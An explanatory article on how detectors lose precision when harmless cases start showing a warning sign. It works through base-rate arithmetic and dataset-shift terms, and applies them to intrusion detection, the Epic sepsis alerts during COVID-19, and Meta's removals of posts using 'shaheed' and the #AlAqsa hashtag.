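# When a warning sign becomes common among harmless cases in a new deployment

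## What a warning sign tells you, and how that can change

A detector is a procedure that sorts cases by whether they look harmful. Hospitals use detectors for dangerous infections, shops for stolen cards, social media companies for banned content, and AI companies for requests that could help someone cause harm. Almost all of these detectors rely on a sign that tends to accompany the harm, such as a fever, a certain word, or clicks too regular to be human, rather than observing the harm itself. Their builders check beforehand that the sign is common among harmful cases and rare among harmless ones.

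A sign that was rare among harmless cases may become common among them when the detector is used in another hospital, another country or another year. Most of the cases it flags can then be harmless, even though the detector hasn't changed and may still catch every harmful case it would have caught before. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much damage this does, and why it differs from the better-known problem of searching for something very rare.

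### The terms, with numbers

A *feature* is an observable property that a detector treats as evidence of harm. A *flag* is the detector's decision that a case looks harmful. The simplest detectors flag every case that has the feature and no others.

Suppose such a detector checks 100,000 cases, of which 1% are harmful, so 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. That 1% is the *base rate*. A base rate is how common something is in a population before anyone looks at evidence about the individual case. Here, the term used alone means the share of cases that are harmful.

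When the builders tested the detector, they found the feature in 80% of harmful cases and in 2% of harmless ones. The 80% is the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful cases that it flags, which other fields call recall or the detection rate. The 2% is its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags. On 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful, it therefore flags 800 harmful ones and 1,980 harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 800 out of 2,780, or 29%.

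Many people expect a much higher number, a habit psychologists call base-rate neglect. Part of the trouble is that "2% false positives" and "71% false alarms" sound contradictory, though both are true of the same detector on the same day. The detector flags 2% of all harmless cases, and 71% of the cases it flags are harmless.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common the feature is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Here it is 80% divided by 2%, or 40. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so it is not evidence either way.

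Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form when one writes probabilities as odds:

odds of harm, given the feature = odds of harm beforehand × likelihood ratio

or, with H for "the case is harmful" and F for "the case has the feature",

P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(F | H) / P(F | not H)]

where P(F | H) means the probability of F among cases for which H is true. In the example the odds beforehand are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 40 gives 40 to 99, and 40 out of 139 is 29%, the same precision as before.

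This form is useful because it separates two things that precision mixes together: the odds beforehand, which depend only on how common harm is, and the likelihood ratio, which depends only on what harmful and harmless cases look like. The likelihood ratio can differ between populations even when the test is the same, because it depends partly on how often the sign appears in harmless cases.

### Two ways for precision to collapse

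Now suppose the detector is used in a new deployment where harmful cases are as common as before and look the same, but 30% of harmless cases show the feature, up from 2%. This is a *benign shift*, a change in what harmless cases look like. The detector still flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful cases, but it now also flags 29,700 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 40 to 2.7 (80% divided by 30%), and precision from 29% to 2.6%.

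In a *prevalence shift*, only the share of cases that are harmful changes, while harmful and harmless cases each look exactly as they did in testing. Suppose that share falls from 1% to 0.1% in deployment. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are now harmful, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless cases, so its precision is about 4%.

| | At testing | After the benign shift | After the prevalence shift |
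|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases per 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 2.7 | 40 |
| Harmful cases flagged | 800 | 800 | 80 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 1,980 | 29,700 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 29% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Only the benign shift has weakened the evidence, although precision is similar after both shifts. After the prevalence shift, a reviewer who works through the flags finds a harmful case about once in 26, against once in 1,000 if she picked cases at random. The feature is still useful, and precision is low because harmful cases are rare. After the benign shift, she finds one in 38, against one in 100 at random, which is a much smaller improvement.

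The two shifts also change the workload in opposite directions. The prevalence shift cuts the number of flags from 2,780 to 2,078, while the benign shift raises it to 30,500. If the operator has only enough reviewers for 2,780 flags, they can open one in eleven after the benign shift. If they choose at random, they will reach about 73 of the 800 flagged harmful cases. The detector and reviewers together then catch 7% of the harm, down from 80%, even though the detector's sensitivity hasn't changed.

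### The classic account, from computer security

The standard treatment of the prevalence problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson asked how good an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a computer network's records for signs of a break-in, would have to be before its flags were worth reading. He began with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

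Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each of which shows up in ten records. That makes 20 intrusion records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The prior odds that a record reflects an intrusion are 1 to 49,999, so a detector needs a likelihood ratio of about 50,000 for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect sensitivity, he calculated a precision of 66%. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, precision was still 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision fell to around 2%, even for a detector that never missed an intrusion.

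He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited far more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Losing 30 points of sensitivity lowers precision by eight points, whereas a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate reduces it nearly to zero. In the published test results he reviewed, a few systems came close to his requirement, but several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He did not expect the problem to ease with time, because faster computers would write more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same pace.

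This argument is hard to fault as an account of rare harm, and it applies to any detector with a very low base rate. But it doesn't consider why the false-positive rate might change. Axelsson tried many values to find how low the rate must be, treating each as a fixed property of the detector that an engineer could measure once and that would stay the same in use. In the terms used above, he worked out what happens when the odds beforehand are very low and took the likelihood ratio as given.

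One of the tests Axelsson reviewed was a large one that Lincoln Labs had run for DARPA, the American defence research agency, using simulated network traffic. The detectors' sensitivity fell sharply when they faced unfamiliar attacks, but their false-positive rates did not rise to match. He suspected that the testers had varied the attacks between the training data and the test data but kept the same background traffic, so the test did not measure how the detectors behaved in "a novel, but benign, situation". He could not confirm this because American export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

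Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, where analysts sift the flags from an organisation's monitoring tools. One analyst put the share of false positives at 99%. When pressed, analysts distinguished between flags raised by a faulty tool and what one of them called "benign triggers", where the rule matches exactly what it was written to match but the cause is innocent. One client sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy records, so every sale sets off the alarm for a database attack. Another team investigated a flood of a kind of network traffic it rarely saw and found that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. The second case is a small example of a benign shift, because the traffic had been unusual,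 and therefore worth investigating, until the new tool made it common.

In a 2024 study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115 million flags that one American supercomputing centre had accumulated over four years, and could tie 0.01% of them to successful attacks. Two of the centre's analysts helped them go through the flags from 2020 to 2022, category by category. At least 49% were benign triggers, counting only clear cases. Some 2.7 million came from outside firms testing the centre's defences, mostly in early 2022 and mostly over a single newly discovered software flaw. Another 1.4 million came from rules about internet addresses, nearly all from one that treats an outside web address on an inside machine as a sign that somebody has taken the machine over. That would be a fair inference on many company networks, but this centre hosts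 websites for its research partners, so such addresses are common there.

The study covers one unusually open network, and nobody ran the same rules elsewhere for comparison. It therefore measures how much innocent activity matches the rules, but not how much that amount has grown since the rules were written. Still, the false-positive rate depends on whether the organisation has research partners or has hired testers that month, so it is not a fixed property of the detector.

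### Why harmless populations change

In 2005, machine-learning researchers had a related argument over whether the base rate ever changes on its own. The question matters for the ROC graph, a popular way of judging detectors that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible setting. People value the graph because its curve is supposed to stay the same when harm becomes more or less common. Webb and Ting doubted this. Their example was a golfer who plays whenever the weather is pleasant and the golfer has free time. Because these features cause the outcome, golf can become more common only if the weather or the golfer's free time changes, and then there is little reason to expect the old error rates to hold.

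Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, answered that in many fields causation runs the other way. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. When it spreads, more people have it, but infected people show these symptoms about as often as before unless the organism mutates. This is a pure prevalence shift, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same.

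They then conceded an exception, which is the important part for benign shift. In mobile-phone fraud, the legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and each group has its own calling habits. If the mix of groups changes, the false-positive rate can change even though no customer is behaving differently.

Suppose the harmless cases in the running example fall into two groups. In the first, 1% of cases show the feature; in the second, 51% do. When the second group makes up 2% of harmless cases, the overall rate is 2%, as the builders found in testing. When it makes up 58%, the overall rate is 30%. The rate rises only because the second group's share has grown. If harmful cases show the feature 80% of the time whichever group they are mixed in with, the feature has a likelihood ratio of 80 against the first group and 1.6 against the second,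 in both testing and deployment. The figure of 40 was an average over the mix of harmless cases in testing.

### Where this sits among the kinds of dataset shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term *dataset shift* for any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies these shifts by which probabilities change. If X stands for the features of a case and Y for its class, here harmful or harmless, four probabilities can change or stay the same: P(X), how common each feature is overall; P(Y), how common each class is; P(X | Y), how common each feature is within each class; and P(Y | X), how likely each class is given the features.

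In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that has to work at night. The pictures are darker, but the right answer for each picture is the same.

In *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same, as in the example's prevalence shift. Label shift has many other names, including prior probability shift, target shift and global drift.

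In *class-conditional shift*, P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) calls this conditional shift. Benign shift is a one-sided case in which P(X | Y) changes only for the harmless class.

Benign shift is easily mistaken for covariate shift because its most visible effect is a change in P(X). In the example, the share of cases with the feature rises from 2.8% to 30.5%. But covariate shift requires that cases with the feature remain as likely to be harmful as before, and here that likelihood falls from 29% to 2.6%. An operator who assumed covariate shift would apply the old 29% to the new flags and conclude that about 8,900 of the 100,000 cases were harmful. An operator who assumed label shift would estimate about 36,500, the number of harmful cases needed to produce a 30.5% flag rate at the old sensitivity and false-positive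 rate. The true number is 1,000, and both operators would be mistaking a change among harmless cases for an increase in harm.

Label shift is a convenient assumption for a statistician, but *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) points out that it rules out any change in what a given class looks like. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) explains that such a change, called a class-conditional shift, is in general impossible to identify from the new cases' features alone. Estimating one therefore takes either further assumptions or an *audit sample*, a random set of cases whose true status somebody checks.

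Researchers don't use these terms consistently. A widely used taxonomy, reproduced in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), would classify benign shift as "concept shift". *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(Y | X), which would also include benign shift. González and colleagues use "concept shift" to mean that the boundary between the classes has moved, as when a regulator redefines what counts as fraud. Benign shift would not count under that definition, because the same acts are harmful as before, but the old sign no longer identifies them well.

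### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

Many detectors produce a score and flag a case when the score passes a *threshold*. Operators often choose the threshold to fit a *false-positive budget*, the false-positive rate they will tolerate. *Calibration transfer* means that a threshold set on one harmless population stays within that budget on another. In the running example, calibration did not transfer, because the budget was 2% and the false-positive rate in the new deployment was 30%.

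Raising the threshold doesn't help with a yes/no feature, because the operator can only flag every case, flag the cases with the feature, or flag none. Anything in between requires choosing cases at random. Axelsson describes such randomised detectors, but as a baseline for judging real ones, not as something to build. If the operator flags a random fifteenth of the cases that have the feature, the false-positive rate returns to 2%, which is within budget. But the detector becomes nearly useless, because sensitivity falls by the same factor, from 80% to about 5%. Precision stays at 2.6%, since choosing at random doesn't change the expected share of flagged cases that are harmful.

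A graded score can do better, because it may still rank harmful cases above harmless ones when both fall on the same side of the old threshold. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the threshold gives 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. Then the scores of all harmless cases rise until 30% of them pass the threshold. At that threshold, the detector now does exactly as badly as the yes/no one, but its ranking has worsened much less. A randomly chosen harmful case used to outscore a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time, and still does 83% of the time. If the operator raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is 2% again, the detector catches about 25% of harmful cases and precision recovers to 11%. Reaching the same false-positive rate by keeping a random share of the yes/no detector's flags would catch only 5%.

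Raising the threshold helps, but only partly, since three-quarters of the harm now gets through, up from a fifth before. How much a higher threshold recovers depends on how the new harmless cases score. If they score just above the old threshold and the harmful ones score far higher, a small increase restores almost everything. If they spread over the same range as the harmful cases, no threshold will separate the two, and the operator needs a different feature.

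## Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 filled hospitals with feverish patients

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 filled American hospitals with feverish patients, and a widely used sepsis alarm began to go off far more often. This is often cited as an example of a benign shift. The rise in alerts is well documented, but it is much less certain whether the extra alerts were false, because the study that counted them did not check which patients had sepsis.

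Sepsis is organ damage that occurs when the body's response to an infection gets out of control. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save lives. But Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* that there is no definitive test for sepsis. Doctors have to infer it from signs such as temperature, heart rate and blood results, all of which can also be affected by other illnesses.

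### What the model computes and what an alert asks for

More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model meant to catch sepsis early. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The features include the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic set the weights using records from three health systems.

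At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software scored each patient every 20 minutes (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). A hospital committee set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

In the two Houston emergency departments described in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a pop-up interrupts nurses and doctors when they open the chart of a patient who has reached the alert threshold. The alert doesn't diagnose sepsis, so someone has to reassess the patient and decide whether to order blood cultures or other tests, or to start antibiotics. Staff spend this time on false alerts as well as correct ones.

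For this detector, a harmful case is a patient who has sepsis or is about to develop it. Every other patient counts as a harmless case, however ill they are.

### The pause at Michigan

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) gave the explanation that later writers have repeated, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They called the alerts spurious and wrote that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts.

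On this reading, fever had been useful evidence of bacterial sepsis because few other patients had it. Then COVID-19 gave fever to many patients without bacterial sepsis, which lowered fever's likelihood ratio. The model's weights were fixed, so a fever still added the same amount to the total, whatever its cause. Fawcett and Flach's example of a pure prevalence shift also involves an infection, but it works only when a single disease is spreading. In this case, a second disease with some of the same symptoms was spreading among patients who should not have triggered an alert.

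This account is plausible and comes from people who were well placed to know, but the letter contains no count of alerts and no estimate of how many were false. It also describes the cause in two slightly different ways, as a change in what fever meant and as a change in patients' "demographic characteristics", which would normally mean traits such as age and sex. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, repeats only the demographic explanation and presents it as settled.

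### Testing the explanation against the alert counts

The counts come from Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned each hospital's data by the date of its first COVID-19 case. At every hospital, they counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day. Because they worked from scores, they could keep counting at Michigan after staff there had stopped seeing the alerts.

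| Week beginning, in days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled between the week beginning three weeks before the first case and the week beginning three weeks after it. This figure is the one most likely to mislead, because hospitals were cancelling elective surgery, which kept or sent home relatively healthy people who would seldom have set off an alert. If the drop of 3,525 patients consisted entirely of such people and nothing else changed, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, and the share would have risen to 14%. Cancellations could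 therefore account for a little under half of the rise.

They can't account for the rest, because removing patients doesn't create alerts, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43%. The timing also supports this. In the first two weeks the hospitals emptied, but the number of alerts hardly changed. From day 14 to day 35 the number of patients was nearly stable, while alerts rose by 44%. The patients by then must have been different from the earlier ones, or much sicker.

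But sicker patients may really have sepsis, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the published counts are compatible with either a fall or a rise in precision. For a rough calculation, suppose that 12% of the 953 earlier daily alerts were correct, which is the precision that researchers had found at Michigan before the pandemic. That makes about 114 correct alerts a day. Precision would then have fallen to 8% if all 410 additional alerts were false, or risen to 38% if they were all correct.

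The answer also depends on what counts as sepsis. The standard definition requires an infection, but it need not be bacterial, so a COVID-19 patient whose organs were failing could meet it. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. If patients like these count as septic, many of the extra alerts were correct, and much of the change was a prevalence shift, in which harm became more common. If only bacterial sepsis counts, the same alerts were false and the change was a benign shift. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response.

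The nurses' complaint was reasonable under any of these interpretations, because they had more alerts to answer when they were least able to handle them. But the evidence that the Michigan case was a benign shift is mainly the judgment of the staff who dealt with the alerts.

### How good the alert was before the pandemic

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) suggests that the model performed poorly even before the pandemic, although the usual account is that the pandemic spoiled a good detector. The study covers 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model reached the threshold of 6 in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

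Those counts imply a sensitivity of 33%, a false-positive rate of 17% and a likelihood ratio of just under 2. The chance of sepsis was 7% for a patient picked at random and 12% for one with an alert. An alert was therefore weaker evidence than the feature in the earlier worked example, which had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 after its benign shift. The pause probably did little harm at Michigan, because the model had flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all those with the condition, whom doctors had not treated promptly on their own.

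Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's response that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but it would also lower the model's sensitivity, which was already only a third.

Bennett and colleagues had earlier found much better results at five Colorado hospitals, with a precision of 44% at a threshold of 5. The false-positive rate there works out at 19%, about the same as Michigan's. Precision was higher because sepsis was more common, at 18% of hospitalisations, and sensitivity was twice as high, at 66%. These differences are partly due to definitions, because the Colorado team identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and counted scores from any point in the stay. The typical alert came seven hours after staff had first tested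 the patient's lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors often check when they suspect sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this timing matters, again at Michigan. When they used every score up to the patient's discharge, a randomly chosen patient with sepsis outscored one without it 87% of the time. When they used only scores from before doctors had ordered treatment or related tests, the figure was 47%, slightly worse than chance. Antibiotics are among the model's features, so the model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. COVID-19 could also have raised scores this way, if doctors were giving antibiotics as a precaution to patients who turned out to have only the virus.

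### The spectrum effect

Comparing hospitals is one way to test whether other illnesses worsen the model's predictions. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from IHPI, the University of Michigan's health-policy institute, describes a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of the three factors matters most, particularly as large referral hospitals may have more of all three.

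Ransohoff and Feinstein described the general problem in 1978. A test can look better in a study than in practice if the study includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Doctors now call this variation in a test's performance the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that few markers are unique to one disease, so conditions similar to the target disease produce false positives. For example, a blood test that helps to diagnose heart failure can also be positive in people with kidney failure.

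An invented test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats illustrates the effect. The first study of the test compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with a healthy group from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of having one. A second study tests people from the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%. With the same 10% base rate, the chance of infection after a positive result falls to 50%.

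The change in the false-positive rate causes most of the drop and would by itself reduce the 78% to 57%. The lower sensitivity accounts for the rest. People with a bad knee are easy to tell from people with an infected throat, but the doctor won't be using the test on them.

A benign shift is the part of the spectrum effect that involves people without the disease. The other part involves people with the disease, who may have milder or less typical illness in one place than in another. Test performance varies a good deal with both. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease that had a likelihood ratio of 17 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure.

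They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, accuracy changed with how common the disease was. The false-positive rate tended to be higher where the disease was more common. This is a problem for anyone correcting a detector for the base rate alone, because places with more disease also tend to have more people who nearly have it.

### A model that can decline to answer

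One possible defence is a model that gives no score when a patient is unlike those in its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, COMPOSER, built with data on 515,720 patients from the emergency departments and intensive care units of two American medical centres.

COMPOSER first compresses a patient's measurements and their times into a shorter list of numbers. It then compares this list with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the list is not similar enough to either, the model returns "indeterminate". Otherwise, another network computes the risk of sepsis. The model returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it, so most of the indeterminate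 windows came from patients without sepsis.

In the second centre's intensive care unit, COMPOSER produced 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about six an hour to just under one. Abstention may not explain the whole reduction, because the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's other components. Precision barely rose, from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in false alarms unless correct alarms also became much rarer or the two figures count alarms differently. About half of the remaining false alarms concerned patients who were seriously ill in some other way or becoming so, such as those who needed a ventilator or had an infection that had not yet damaged their organs. The spectrum effect would lead one to expect false alarms among such patients, because their conditions resemble sepsis.

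Shashikumar and colleagues also trained a version on patients admitted up to March 2019 and tested it on later patients, and it performed well. But the later period ended in February 2020, just before the first COVID-19 wave, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would have performed in the situation Michigan faced. There is reason to doubt that abstaining would have been enough, because the model sets aside patients who look unfamiliar. A COVID-19 patient whose fever, heart rate and blood results resembled those of earlier sepsis patients would have looked familiar and received a high score. Abstaining would have helped only with patients whose combinations of signs were new to the model.

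It is also unclear what a nurse should do with an "indeterminate" result. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some of these results could prompt additional laboratory tests.

### Epic's revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital trains or adjusts on its own past patients. This version replaces the fixed-weight formula with a large set of decision trees, which can weigh the same fever differently depending on the patient's other features. As of August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

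Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. One was Michigan, which had resumed using the original model's alerts before switching to the new version in November 2024. The new version did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from their published error rates.

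| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 6% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 4% | 15 | 20% |

Precision was 20% at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was less than half as common there as at Michigan. With Michigan's likelihood ratio, the lower base rate would have reduced precision to about 6%. Precision was higher because a far smaller share of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis scored above the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital could not safely have used another's.

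Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, with more complicated patients and longer stays. However, some of the difference may come from the sepsis cases, because more of those at these centres began after admission, when sepsis is harder to predict.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests one version of the model in different parts of one health system, Mass General Brigham in the northeastern United States. The model scored 198,494 encounters without showing staff the results. In the emergency department, a score from shortly before sepsis began was higher than a score from a patient without sepsis 90% of the time. The figure was 82% on ordinary wards and 76% in intensive care. This measure does not depend on how common sepsis is, so the base rate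 can't explain the decline. Dutta and colleagues attribute it to the intensive care patients without sepsis, many of whom already have abnormal vital signs or failing organs.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that 95% of the clinical measurements examined were significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 38% were in its intensive care unit. White blood cell counts, a standard sign of infection, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it in some departments. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages exaggerate the contrast if intensive care had far fewer patients.

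Across Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. Precision was 11%, and it was 7% and 6% under two other official definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no decline over the six months of their study, but no new epidemic arrived in that time. Training on local records fits the model to a hospital's past patients, and in April 2020 no hospital had past COVID-19 patients to train on.

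## The word "shaheed" and the al-Aqsa hashtag on Meta's platforms

For years Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" for anyone on its list of dangerous people. Meta took the word to mean "martyr" and treated it as praise. But many Arabic speakers use it for almost anyone who has died in a war, an attack or an accident. The word had been common in harmless posts all along, whereas sepsis alarms started having problems when a new disease arrived. Meta's rule didn't fit Arabic usage because it was based on how English speakers use "martyr".

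### A rule with no exceptions

Meta does not publish its list, which draws on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Until December 2023 it banned praise of anyone in the list's most dangerous tier, although users could report on these people, condemn them or discuss them neutrally. Those exceptions did not cover the word "shaheed". If a newspaper used it for a listed person, Meta removed the article and gave the newspaper's account a severe strike. Meta could suspend an account that had enough strikes. In December 2023 Meta replaced the ban on praise with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references", but it kept removing the word.

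These details come from the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta had asked for its advice on the word. The Board gave examples of posts the rule would remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road whose name includes "shaheed" and the name of a listed person. In another, a human rights worker describes how a government executed a listed person without trial.

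Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The number of removals doesn't show how many were mistakes, but Meta also accepted that it had been removing harmless posts that weren't meant as praise, particularly posts by Arabic speakers.

### Why "martyr" was a poor guide

"Shaheed" can mean someone who bears witness or someone who dies while performing a religious duty. People also use it for soldiers who die for their country and for victims of natural disasters or terrorism. New Zealand's government told the Board that it had used the plural, "shuhada", for the people killed in the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings. "Shaheed" is also a first name and a surname, and many other languages have borrowed the word. "Martyr" has a narrower range of meanings in English and usually implies that the person died for a just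 cause.

Nobody has published the rates needed to calculate the word's likelihood ratio, so this example uses the invented figures from the first worked example. Suppose that 80% of posts praising a dead militant call him a "martyr" in English or "shaheed" in Arabic. If only 2% of other English posts about him use "martyr", the word has a likelihood ratio of 40. If 30% of other Arabic posts about him use "shaheed", because people there customarily give the title to anyone killed in the conflict, the ratio is 2.7. The Arabic ratio is low because people often use the word without meaning praise, so an accurate translation would not raise it.

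The Board distinguished two kinds of wrongful removal. In the first, a moderator or a program removed a post about somebody who wasn't on the list, which was a mistake even under Meta's own rule. In the second, Meta applied the rule correctly to a post that praised nobody, such as the complaint about the road. An audit that checked removals against the rule would count that removal as correct. It is a false positive only if "harmful" means what the rule was meant to prevent. This problem is common in detecting banned content, because the company that runs the detector also defines the harm.

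After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing "shaheed". Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or organisation. This is good evidence that the word alone is a poor sign of support for terrorism. But the researchers could see only posts that were still online, not those Meta had already removed. Most of the posts also fell outside the rule, which applied only to listed people, so the study doesn't measure how often the rule led to mistakes.

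Meta told the Board that people used and understood "shaheed" the same way during the war as before it. Even so, the word could have become more common among harmless posts, because mourners write a larger share of all posts when more people die. Fawcett and Flach described this kind of benign shift among phone customers.

### The blocked hashtag

Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families had been growing in East Jerusalem when, on 7 May 2021, Israeli police entered the al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, during prayers. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that the Israeli response to the demonstrations had injured 1,000 Palestinians by 10 May, and that at least 32 Israeli officers were also hurt. People were posting about these events under the hashtag #AlAqsa when Instagram, which Meta owns, began hiding it from search results.

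The fullest explanation of the hashtag block is in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) by BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct after the Oversight Board called for an independent investigation. A worker in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group that shares the mosque's name. Users reported the problem on 11 May, and Meta explained the error publicly the next day.

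BSR mentions only the hidden search results, but BuzzFeed News, which saw employees' internal messages in May 2021, reported that Instagram also removed posts. According to BSR, a person chose the term and the software blocked it as instructed, whereas BuzzFeed News attributed the mistake to Meta's "content moderation system", which could suggest faulty software.

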